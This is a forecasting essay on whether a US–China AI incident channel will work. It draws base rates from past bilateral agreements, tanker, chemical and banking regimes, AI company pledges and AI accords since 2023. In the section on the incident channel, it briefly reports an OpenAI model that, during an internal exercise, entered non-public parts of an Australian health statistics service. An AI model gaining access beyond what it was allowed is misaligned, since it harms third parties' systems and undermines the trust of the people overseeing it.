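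A suspension would have to last nearly all of 2028 to prevent any use in that year, and only the break that began in 2022 covered most of a calendar year. Still, Amanda Hsiao, in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), expects tensions over Taiwan to rise before the 2028 elections. In the same collection, Su Liuqiang observes that high-level contact between the two countries tends to stop without pressure from their presidents. That may be a bigger danger than a formal suspension, because talks can lapse without one, as the cyber talks did. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the first US–China AI talks, in 2024, produced no meaningful progress.

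### How the definition changes the rate

In the table, the two telephone links are one case, dated from the 2008 defence line, and the two memoranda are another. Phase One is too recent for the ten-year column.

| What counts as survival | At 5 years | At 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither government has formally ended it | 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
| In force and in use at that point | 3 of 5 | 3 of 4 |
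| No suspension of contacts or major breach so far | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |

The cyber pledge and Phase One fail the middle test. Some Phase One provisions are still in force, but China did not meet the purchase targets before they expired. The 2014 memoranda are the only success in the last row, and they would count as a failure if the *Decatur* incident were classed as a major breach.

The middle row is closest to the forecasting question. It gives 60% at five years, or 57% with Laplace's correction. The question covers only 2.3 years, and the two failures involved promises that demanded more than sending a message, so 60% to 70% is a reasonable starting point for the incident channel, lower than the 80% from US–Soviet warning agreements. An announcement of annual review meetings would justify a higher estimate, because reviews helped Incidents at Sea last and because governments usually announce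 meetings, which a resolver could check.

Five cases are too few for a precise estimate. With three successes, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 15% to 95%. The failures also cluster in time. In early 2023 the maritime meetings were suspended, the defence minister was refusing calls, and the cyber pledge and the Phase One purchases had already failed. A search under fixed rules would add less famous cases, such as the 1979 science and technology agreement and the 2021 joint declaration on climate.

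The soft law row in the table below combines the 2014 memoranda and the cyber pledge with the six export control arrangements, which are also non-binding. The memoranda and the pledge also appear in the US–China row, so the two rows are not independent evidence for a forecaster who combines the classes. The US–China row counts an agreement as surviving only if it is in use. The arms control row considers only legal status, and by that standard the US–China survival rates would be 100%.

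| Class | Agreements | Survival at 5 years | Survival at 10 years | Known major violations | Fit with the incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft law on security and technology | 8 agreed, 8 began operating | 75% (75%) | 75% (75%) | 2: commercial cyber theft after 2015, and unsafe encounters despite the 2014 memoranda (China disputes both) | Moderate: the same legal form, but most cases are clubs of like-minded suppliers |
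| US–China agreements before 2023 | 5 agreed, 5 took effect | 60% (60%) | 75% (75%), from 4 cases | 3: the two above and the Phase One purchase shortfall | Strong: the same governments and mostly shallow promises, but a very small sample |

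## What agreements carried out by private firms predict

Private companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models, so a government that signs an AI accord can usually keep it only by getting companies to comply. For predicting whether they will, international agreements on oil tankers, chemical plants, banks and diamond traders are better precedents than agreements on missiles. Their results have been very mixed. Shipowners widely obeyed one part of a treaty on oil tankers, for example, while captains widely ignored another.

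### From the treaty to the company

Before a treaty changes what a company does, governments have to agree on a duty and each put it into national law, companies have to adjust, and an inspector or supervisor has to check that they have. For the incident channel, an American rule would have to make AI companies report serious incidents to the US government. A company would then have to notice an incident and report it, US officials would have to recognise that it was serious, and their message would have to reach Beijing in time. If noticing, reporting, recognising and relaying each had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, Chinese officials would learn of about 66% of serious incidents.

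Some of the rules already exist. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require them to report within 72 hours. But those reports go to state officials, and both deadlines are slow for a crisis line.

Countries often take years to write an agreement into national law. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the law needed to carry it out until October 1998, and the country didn't declare its commercial chemical plants until 2000, about three years late. A similar delay would outlast the forecasting period for the incident channel.

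Companies, unlike armies, can also move to a jurisdiction with laxer laws, as Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues point out in *Signed but Not Sealed*. They mention that Meta withheld a model from the European Union. They also found that arms control agreements with tougher verification did not have larger ratification gaps, and they take this as a reason to be less sure that strict rules drive companies abroad. This is weak evidence about companies, because those agreements bind states.

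The number of companies matters more for some duties than for others. If 90% of tankers stop dumping oil, most of the oil stays out of the sea. But if a single company could cause a disaster by ignoring a limit on AI training, high average compliance is not enough. If ten companies are each 95% likely to comply, independently of one another, the chance that all ten do is about 60%.

### Two sets of rules for the same tankers

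Until the 1950s, a tanker that had delivered its oil usually took on seawater as ballast and to wash out its tanks, and the captain dumped the oily mixture overboard before reaching port. In *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, Mitchell (1995) estimates the leftover oil at about 0.4% of the cargo, or 400 tons for an average tanker. Across the world's fleet, this came to a million tons or more a year, twice as much as accidents spilled.

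MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, addressed the practice in two ways. Some of its rules limit what a captain may discharge. Near the coast, a discharge must leave no visible trace of oil. Farther out, a tanker may release at most 60 litres of oil per mile, and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over a ballast voyage. Since the leftover oil is about 0.4% of the cargo, the last limit requires a captain to keep more than 98% of it on board.

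Other rules require equipment. Large tankers built after 1982 must have separate tanks that keep seawater ballast away from the oil, and a system that washes the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. Older large tankers need at least one of the two.

The shipping industry much preferred the discharge limits. According to Mitchell, separate ballast tanks added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, whereas careful handling of the leftover oil could save $17,000 a voyage. Most shipping states also objected to the equipment rules, but accepted them largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

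Owners nevertheless installed the equipment, while many captains kept exceeding the discharge limits. In *Regime Design Matters*, Mitchell found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment rules. By the end of 1991, more than 90% of large tankers in each age group had the required equipment. No comparable percentage exists for discharges, because most happened unseen, but oil industry surveys from the 1970s suggested that independent tankers were discharging many times the limit. The possible saving of $17,000 probably meant little to independent owners, since the oil they carried usually belonged to someone else.

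Companies complied better with the rule that cost them more, which is unusual because high compliance often means only that a rule required little change. Both sets of rules covered the same countries over the same period, so Mitchell could attribute the difference in compliance to the rules' design, which most studies of treaties can't do.

The equipment rules worked mainly because they made violations hard to commit. An owner who wanted a tanker without the required tanks needed a shipyard to build it, a classification society (a private body that inspects ships and certifies their construction) to approve it, and an insurer to cover it. None of them had much to gain from helping. They were also checking ships before the treaty existed, so governments did not have to pay for a new inspection system. If a ship was built without the tanks anyway, an inspector in any port could see that they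 were missing. Illegal discharges were harder to catch because a captain could release oil at night and be far away before anyone found the slick.

The equipment rules also gave governments that wanted to enforce them the power to do so. Any port state could detain a ship that lacked the equipment, which immediately cost the owner money. When a tanker exceeded the limit of 60 litres a mile, only the courts of its flag state (the country where the owner had registered it) could prosecute, and countries with large shipping industries had little interest in doing so. Mitchell (1994) concludes in *Heterogeneities at Two Levels* that the successful rules prevented most violations and deterred the rest.

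Governments later took the same approach to double hulls, which the industry resisted until the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989. The United States then required them on its own, and MARPOL's members followed in 1992. *Unnecessary risks created by uncontrolled rocket reentries* (2022), which recommends similar cooperation on falling rocket parts, reports that the 150 states that have ratified the change account for 98% of the world's shipping tonnage. That figure doesn't measure how many tankers comply.

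Private checks restrain only shipowners who need reputable insurers. *Who pays for a shadow fleet oil spill?* (Gehrke 2026) describes the *Caroline Bezengi*, a tanker carrying Russian crude that ran aground off Oman in June 2026. It had no publicly identified insurer, and its claimed registration was in Cameroon, which had suspended its register in February. Between 2024 and mid-2025, Estonia and Finland radioed more than 2,000 tankers to ask for their insurance documents. Over nine in ten provided a certificate, but about a third of the certificates came from sanctioned Russian or Russian-linked insurers, and no government has disclosed how many were genuine. A Chinese AI company with domestic chips and government backing would be just as hard for Western insurers or cloud providers to restrain.

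### Chemical plants, banks and diamonds

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a company that handles listed chemicals above certain quantities reports to a national authority, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The thresholds depend on how dangerous the chemical is. For phosgene, a common industrial chemical that armies used as a weapon in the First World War, companies must declare production above 30 tonnes a year. OPCW inspectors then visit a selection of the declared plants and compare the records with what they find.

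Routine visits can't catch a plant that nobody has declared. To look for one, a member can request a challenge inspection of another member. Wasil and colleagues say this inspection can happen within 12 hours of notice and can't be refused. But no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so the threat is largely untested.

The OPCW keeps its inspection reports confidential, so there is no public compliance rate for chemical plants. The nearest figure is the share of member states with laws that covered all the key measures, which was roughly 60% in about 2020. Such laws probably cover a much larger share of the world's chemical industry, since the countries without them tend to have few plants.

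The Basel accords set a minimum ratio of a bank's capital to its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Central banks and regulators on the Basel Committee agree on the minimum, which has no legal force until each national regulator writes it into its own rules. Banks then report their ratios to their regulator. A bank that falls short may have to stop paying dividends, and in the worst case it loses its licence. At the end of 2015, every large international bank in the Committee's sample met the main minimum under Basel III, the version drawn up after the 2008 financial crisis.

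That 100% is less impressive than it looks, because large banks calculate many of the risk weights themselves. In 2013 the Committee compared how banks rated the same borrowers and found that the differences could move a bank's capital ratio up to two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark. Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements days before the Swiss authorities arranged its rescue in March 2023. An AI company that tests its own models against its own danger thresholds has similar freedom to reach a result that suits it.

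National regulators have been less punctual than the banks. They agreed to apply the last parts of Basel III from January 2023, but the European Union did not apply most of them until January 2025, and the United States and Britain had still not done so by then.

Under the Kimberley Process, which began in 2003, governments certify that the rough diamonds they export have not financed rebel armies, and members don't trade rough diamonds with non-members. Members account for more than 99% of world production, but nobody has measured how many of their certificates are accurate. Smugglers kept taking diamonds out of the Central African Republic after the scheme suspended its exports in 2013.

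The main limit on the Kimberley Process is its definition of a conflict diamond, which covers only diamonds that rebels sell to fund wars against recognised governments. When Zimbabwe's security forces killed diggers in the Marange diamond fields in 2008, diamonds from those fields did not fit the definition. Members can change the definition only by consensus. Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped to create the scheme, left in 2011. Supporters argue that the trade in conflict diamonds has shrunk greatly, but the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone, which had supplied many of them, ended in 2002, before the scheme started.

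### How AI companies have kept their own pledges

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen AI companies accepted eight voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated. Their promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting on risks, and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scores each company on whether its own publications up to the end of 2024 show that it had done each one. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and item. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

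The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with about 40% for the other ten companies.

The weakest commitment was the one on securing model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The article also gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.) Offering rewards to outsiders who find flaws did little better, at 34%. The individual items show a pattern:

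| Item | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

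Companies did best on items that help to sell a product or require only membership. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, both through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Sharing such information is the item closest to what the incident channel requires of companies.

The 53% measures disclosure, though it is often called a compliance rate. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it scored zero for it, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security measures in public. Other scoring choices raised the average. Companies received credit for helpful steps even if they also undermined those steps, and eight companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Without those eight companies' labelling points, the average falls to about 50%. The study also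 has no baseline, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anything.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to score. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, setting out the level of risk it would consider intolerable. According to the law firm Freshfields, the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. By late 2025, METR's online list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories, or 60%. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower, and counting them would raise the rate to 70%.

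None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI) had published a framework. Three companies are too few to estimate a rate from, but a forecaster shouldn't apply the 60% to Chinese companies without evidence that they behave like the other signatories.

The 60% figure covers only publication. Nobody has a figure for the more important promise to hold back dangerous models, because each company sets its own threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it.

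Anthropic made a similar promise before Seoul, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous ability. It dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. The pledge lasted 29 months, about two months longer than the forecasting period for the incident channel.

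Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act on safety, and a company might find the highest safeguards impossible to achieve alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

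According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word. In its defence, Anthropic announced the change openly, and it had already implemented the previous level of safeguards in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost. But a company that keeps a promise while it is easy to keep and revises it before it becomes burdensome is doing what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect of a government. The policy is still in force and had reached version 3.3 by May 2026.

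### Which AI provisions resemble tanker equipment

Only 60% of the Seoul signatories had published a safety framework, while more than 90% of tankers had the required ballast tanks, even though the two are equally easy to check. The most likely reason is that nobody could stop a company without a framework from selling its models, whereas a tanker without the tanks couldn't easily get insurance and risked detention in port. DuPont and other chemical companies had a different reason to comply with the Montreal Protocol, since they could sell substitutes for the chemicals it restricted.

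The companies best placed to act as gatekeepers for AI are probably those that supply computing power. *Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025), whose recommendations are not official UN positions, notes that airlines already check passenger lists and banks already check identities for governments. It argues that checks on computing power would need fairly few companies to cooperate, because so few control it.

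The provisions most like tanker equipment are therefore those that a supplier or inspector can check before a company acts. Examples are location-reporting hardware in AI chips before export, registration of large data centres before they get power, and an independent security audit before a company can rent enough chips to train a frontier model. A forecaster could start at about 90% compliance for these, but only if someone has the power and incentive to refuse a company that hasn't complied, and at about 60% if others can only see whether it has. The required measure must also prevent the harm itself, as a separate ballast tank does by keeping oil out of the water. A published safety framework may not, because the company can ignore it.

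Discharge limits are a better comparison for limits on secret training runs, promises to pause when risks become intolerable, bans on particular uses and rules requiring human control of military decisions. Violations happen out of sight, and the government with jurisdiction may not want to find them. These provisions have no good base rate, and a high rate of self-reported compliance should barely raise the estimate of actual compliance. Safety tests that companies run on their own models are closer to Basel, because supervisors can see the result but depend on the company's measurements.

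The incident channel contains both types. Officials can staff and test the line without help from companies, and it is relatively easy to check whether they have. The forecasting question covers only staffing and testing, so the record of private firms gives little reason to change the starting estimate of 60% to 70%. A company's duty to report its own incidents is much more like a discharge limit, so a real alert is less likely to go through in an emergency than the question is to resolve yes.

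The row below covers MARPOL, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1988 Basel Accord and the Kimberley Process. All four are well known, so the survival rates may not be typical of the class. MARPOL, counted from its 1978 revision, is the only one that was not operating five years after governments agreed on it. The AI companies' pledges are too recent to include.

| Class | Agreements | Survival at 5 years | Survival at 10 years | Known major violations | Fit with the incident channel |
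|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements carried out by private firms | 4 agreed, 4 took effect | 100% (75%) | 100% (100%) | 3: tanker discharges above the limits, Syria's use of chemical weapons, and diamond smuggling from the Central African Republic | Weak for whether the line operates, but strong for whether companies would report the incidents it is meant for |

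## What AI accords made since 2023 have delivered

Governments' own AI accords are closer in subject to the incident channel than tanker treaties or naval agreements are. They are too new to have a five-year survival rate, since the Bletchley Declaration only turned three in November 2026. But a forecaster can still check whether governments have kept their promises so far. They have mostly held the meetings and set up the bodies they promised, but their promises to limit what they do with AI are nearly impossible to score.

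### Who joined and who stayed out

The main multilateral accords fall into four groups: the AI summits and the network of safety institutes that grew out of them, declarations on military AI, a Council of Europe treaty, and two new UN mechanisms.

| Accord | Date | Who joined | Who stayed out or objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Russia did not attend |
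| US-led declaration on military AI | Nov 2023 | Nearly 60 countries by the end of 2024 | China, Russia |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI | Sept 2024 | About 60 countries | China |
| Council of Europe convention | Sept 2024 | More than 15 signatories, including the US and the EU | China took no part in drafting it |
| UN Global Digital Compact | Sept 2024 | UN members, without a vote | Russia objected |
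| Network of AI safety institutes | Nov 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | China is not a member |
| Paris summit statement | Feb 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | US, Britain |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI | Feb 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending | US, China |
| Vote to appoint the UN scientific panel | Feb 2026 | 117 countries in favour | US and Paraguay voted against |
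| New Delhi summit declaration | Feb 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | No major AI power |

Only three of these eleven accords were accepted by both the United States and China: the Bletchley Declaration, the Global Digital Compact and the New Delhi declaration. All three are non-binding and consist mostly of general principles. The accords with the widest membership tend to have the least demanding commitments, which is the same selection effect that makes compliance rates misleading for older agreements.

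Governments also change their minds about who they will sign with. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul under Joe Biden, refused in Paris under Donald Trump and signed again in New Delhi. It backed the first International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley, but withheld support from the second edition in February 2026. The network of safety institutes survived the change of president, although its members dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025.

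China's refusals are harder to interpret. China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint on military AI, which called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in a meeting with Biden, so the principle can't have been the obstacle. Beijing may have disliked other parts of the blueprint or preferred to make the promise directly to Washington. In either case, a refusal to sign a multilateral text is weak evidence about what a government would accept bilaterally.

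The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty in the table. It requires parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it exempts national security and lets each party decide how to apply the rules to private companies. At the end of 2025 no signatory had ratified it, so its ratification gap was 100%.

The AI convention's sixteen months without a ratification are not a sign of failure, because the Council's treaties usually start slowly. Its cybercrime convention, which also needed five ratifications, including three from Council members, entered into force 31 months after opening for signature. Its 1981 data protection convention took 56 months. At those speeds, the AI convention would enter into force between April 2027 and May 2029, though this range is rough because it rests on two cases.

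### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to hold such talks. The two sides published separate summaries but no joint statement, and they did not hold a second round under Biden.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022, so the promise didn't require it to change anything, and neither government offered the other a way to check compliance.

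The Trump administration restarted efforts at dialogue at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the two governments had agreed to hold talks. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials wanted to meet before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. They did so during the eighth round of US–China trade consultations, about four months after the May agreement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

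China's commerce ministry accurately described this as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, but the description could mislead anyone counting meetings, because the Geneva round had taken place 28 months earlier. The forecast for the incident channel covers 2.3 years. If someone had asked in May 2024 whether the dialogue begun in Geneva would still be in use after that length of time, the answer would have been no, because this meeting came a couple of weeks too late.

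Analysts at Fudan University note that diplomats and science officials shaped the first round of the dialogue, whereas trade negotiators do most of the coordination on AI issues in the new one. They consider the trade teams a fairly frequent and stable channel, and expect the dialogue to lean towards export controls as a result. I think the AI talks are now less likely to lapse through neglect, because trade teams meet often, but a trade dispute could now stop them.

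### Two versions of the September agreement

Washington and Beijing announced the September agreement separately, and their lists differ in content as well as wording. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives Beijing's version, with AI as the seventh of eight items. Quotations from the American version come from Stan's report of the White House fact sheet.

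| | White House | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

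A meeting in October would have met Washington's deadline but not Beijing's. The difference in terminology could matter more than the difference in deadlines. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the term does not appear in Beijing's list. If American officials come to use it only for the most capable models, China might treat the failure of an ordinary AI system in a power grid as an incident when the United States would not.

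The governments also disagree about what the talks are for. In late September, a Chinese spokesperson quoted in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S.* (2026) said that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, with the US dialogue alongside it. Michael Kratsios had just rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control", according to Stan. The two governments could still run an alert line despite this disagreement, but it makes the dialogue less likely to lead to deeper cooperation.

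Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, was more hopeful. Quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), he saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an attempt to make stability more durable. The same article reports that the Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details.

### What happened in November

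Both governments had promised another exchange for November, but it is unclear whether they held it. On 10 November Scott Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. A week later EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date. Trump and Xi met on 19 November and discussed AI. No report of a separate session between officials seems to have appeared by early December.

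The governments kept the promise if a conversation between the presidents counts as the "next exchange", but probably missed it if the exchange had to be a session of the dialogue. The second reading is more natural, since the September session was a meeting of officials. The lack of any announcement also suggests that no session took place, because the governments do publicise such meetings. For example, the US–China trade board, which came out of the same summits, held its first meeting on 13 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

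Shenzhen produced two new understandings, both oral as far as the public record shows. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for the technology. He added that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, BigGo Finance reports. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches.

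The other understanding, which Bessent described to CNBC the day after the meeting, concerns human involvement in military decisions. Xi's reported statement was more general and didn't mention military decisions. In Xinhua's Russian-language account, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), he called on both countries to prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work more than a week after the summit.

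The narrow version of Bessent's account requires a human to be involved in launching a major military operation, and neither government would have to change anything it is known to do to comply. The broad version covers any military decision and could reach ship defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles, depending on how the two sides define AI. If they ever write the understanding down, they will probably choose something close to the narrow version. AsiaOne reports that Bessent insisted competition over AI would not affect the agreement, and the narrow version could well survive that competition because it would not require either government to change its known practices.

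### The incident channel after ten weeks

The channel had made no visible progress by early December. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Both questions were still open in mid-November, and the Shenzhen summit doesn't appear to have settled them.

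The missing definitions would matter in practice. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is unclear whether the United States should alert China to such an event. The victim was a third country and the harm was small, but a model gaining unauthorised access might also be an early warning. Christopher LaRoche, whose argument EconoTimes summarises, warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

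Chinese commentators had expected November to settle some of this. 玉渊谭天 listed a shared classification of risks as the first task, ahead of the alert procedure, because the two governments can't agree on what to report until they agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. The commentary also quotes a California state senator who thinks his state could build trust with China while the federal government moves slowly. A commentary in Caixin proposes that the next talks cover what developers must do before they release a system, since an alert line only helps once something has gone wrong.

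This does not mean the channel has failed. Even the 1963 hotline, which had a signed memorandum, took about ten weeks after the signing to start working.

### Nineteen promises and their results

The table below covers promises that a government will do, or refrain from doing, something specific. It leaves out the general principles in the Paris and New Delhi declarations, which contain nothing an observer could check. The multilateral rows stop at the end of February 2026, just after the New Delhi summit, and the US–China rows run to early December.

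| Type | Promise | Parties and date | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting | Hold a summit in South Korea | Bletchley participants, Nov 2023 | May 2024 | Done, about three weeks late |
| Meeting | Hold a summit in France | Bletchley participants, Nov 2023 | Nov 2024 | Done, three months late |
| Report | Publish a scientific report on AI risks | Bletchley participants, Nov 2023 | Before the Seoul summit | Done, as an interim version |
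| Meeting | Hold a summit in India | Paris hosts and India, Feb 2025 | None | Done, Feb 2026 |
| Meeting | Hold AI talks | US and China, Nov 2023 | None | Done, May 2024 |
| Meeting | Hold an AI dialogue | US and China, May 2026 | None | Done, Sept 2026 |
| Meeting | Hold the next exchange | US and China, Sept 2026 | Nov 2026 | Unclear |
| Meeting | Hold a first UN dialogue on AI governance | UN members, Aug 2025 | July 2026 | Not due by the cut-off |
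| Body | Create a network of safety institutes | Ten countries and the EU, May 2024 | None | Done, Nov 2024 |
| Body | Create a UN scientific panel | UN members, Sept 2024 | None | Done, Feb 2026 |
| Body | Open the incident channel | US and China, Sept 2026 | None | Too young |
| Limit | Propose thresholds for severe AI risks | 27 countries and the EU, May 2024 | Before the Paris summit | Dropped |
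| Limit | Review and oversee military AI | US-led declaration, Nov 2023 | None | No way to tell |
| Limit | Use military AI responsibly | Seoul blueprint, Sept 2024 | None | No way to tell |
| Limit | Use military AI responsibly | A Coruña declaration, Feb 2026 | None | No way to tell |
| Limit | Keep AI consistent with human rights | Council of Europe signatories, Sept 2024 | None | Not in force |
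| Limit | Keep humans in control of nuclear use | US and China, Nov 2024 | None | No way to tell |
| Limit | Have "minimum guardrails" | US and China, Nov 2026 | None | Too vague |
| Limit | Involve humans in military AI decisions | US and China, Nov 2026 | None | Too vague |

The dropped promise is the most instructive. In Seoul, ministers agreed to develop proposals for thresholds at which an AI model's risks would become severe, for discussion before the next summit. That would have been a first step towards a common limit. The French hosts of that summit widened the agenda to jobs, energy and investment, and the Paris statement contained no thresholds. Nobody withdrew or announced that the work had ended.

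| Type | Promises | Delivered | Dropped | Uncountable | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings and reports | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 of 6 |
| New bodies | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Limits on conduct | 8 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 of 1 |
| All | 19 | 8 | 1 | 10 | 8 of 9 (89%) |

More than half of the promises don't count towards any rate. Three are too recent to judge, six are too vague or too hard for outsiders to check, and whether the November exchange counts as a kept promise depends on the definition of "exchange". If it counts as a failure, the rate for meetings falls to six of seven, or 86%.

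The 89% overall rate mostly reflects governments attending meetings, so it is not a sound basis for forecasting whether they would keep to a limit on AI development. For limits, the rate could be anywhere from zero to 88%, because seven of the promises can't be counted as either kept or broken.

Governments have also been much better at keeping promises than at meeting deadlines. Five of the eight promises they kept had no deadline. Of the four promises with a deadline and a clear result, they kept one on time, kept two late and dropped the other. Forecasters should therefore give a noticeably lower probability to governments doing something by a particular date than to their ever doing it.

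Some newer accords could eventually be added. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. In November the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. Asked about it, a Chinese spokesperson criticised closed and exclusive "small circles", according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). Both powers are signing AI accords with their own partners faster than with each other. If those accords last, they will probably look like the suppliers' clubs, and they have little bearing on a line between Washington and Beijing.

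### What this adds to the forecast

Governments have promised to create an incident channel, and they have kept both of their other promises to create AI bodies. The safety institutes' network took six months to set up and the UN panel took seventeen, so the 27 months available for the channel should be enough. But with only two cases, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends down to 16%. Governments also have not yet created any AI body that needs both China and the United States to run it. China does not belong to the network, and the United States voted against appointing the panel.

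The Geneva dialogue is the only completed case with the same two governments, and it lapsed after one meeting. The current talks have done slightly better. They held one session on schedule, but the next was apparently missed or merged into a summit. The talks also depend on trade relations. The tariff truce expires in January 2027, and AsiaOne suggests that Trump and Xi will decide what happens to it at their fourth meeting of the year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

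On balance, these accords support an estimate in the lower half of the 60% to 70% range from earlier US–China agreements, but they are too few to justify moving outside it. Events over the next few months should matter more than anything in the table. If the two governments name contact points or announce a test by mid-2027, about 75% would be reasonable. If officials have not met again by then, the channel will look much like the Geneva dialogue, and I would go below 50%.

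| Class | Agreements | Survival at 5 years | Survival at 10 years | Known major violations | Fit with the incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accords since 2023 | 19 promises, 9 with a clear result | Too young | Too young | None proven, though governments dropped the Seoul promise on risk thresholds | Strong in subject, but no completed body includes both the US and China as willing members |

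## Adjusting for weak verification

Many older agreements, like most promises to limit AI, are hard for outsiders to check, so their compliance records look better than they should. A forecaster who takes a base rate from them needs to correct for undetected violations, then ask whether an AI accord would be easier or harder to check.

### What a good record can hide

Dividing the observed violation rate by the detection rate, which is the share of actual violations that become known, gives the true violation rate. For example, if 6% of a treaty's parties have been caught violating it and only 20% of violations come to light, about 30% of the parties broke it.

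The estimate depends heavily on the detection rate, which nobody can measure directly because that would require counting the violations nobody has found. At a detection rate of 40%, the true rate in this example would be 15%, and at 10% it would be 60%. The formula also assumes that every accusation is correct. If observers wrongly accuse 2% of the parties that comply, the estimate falls from 30% to 22%.

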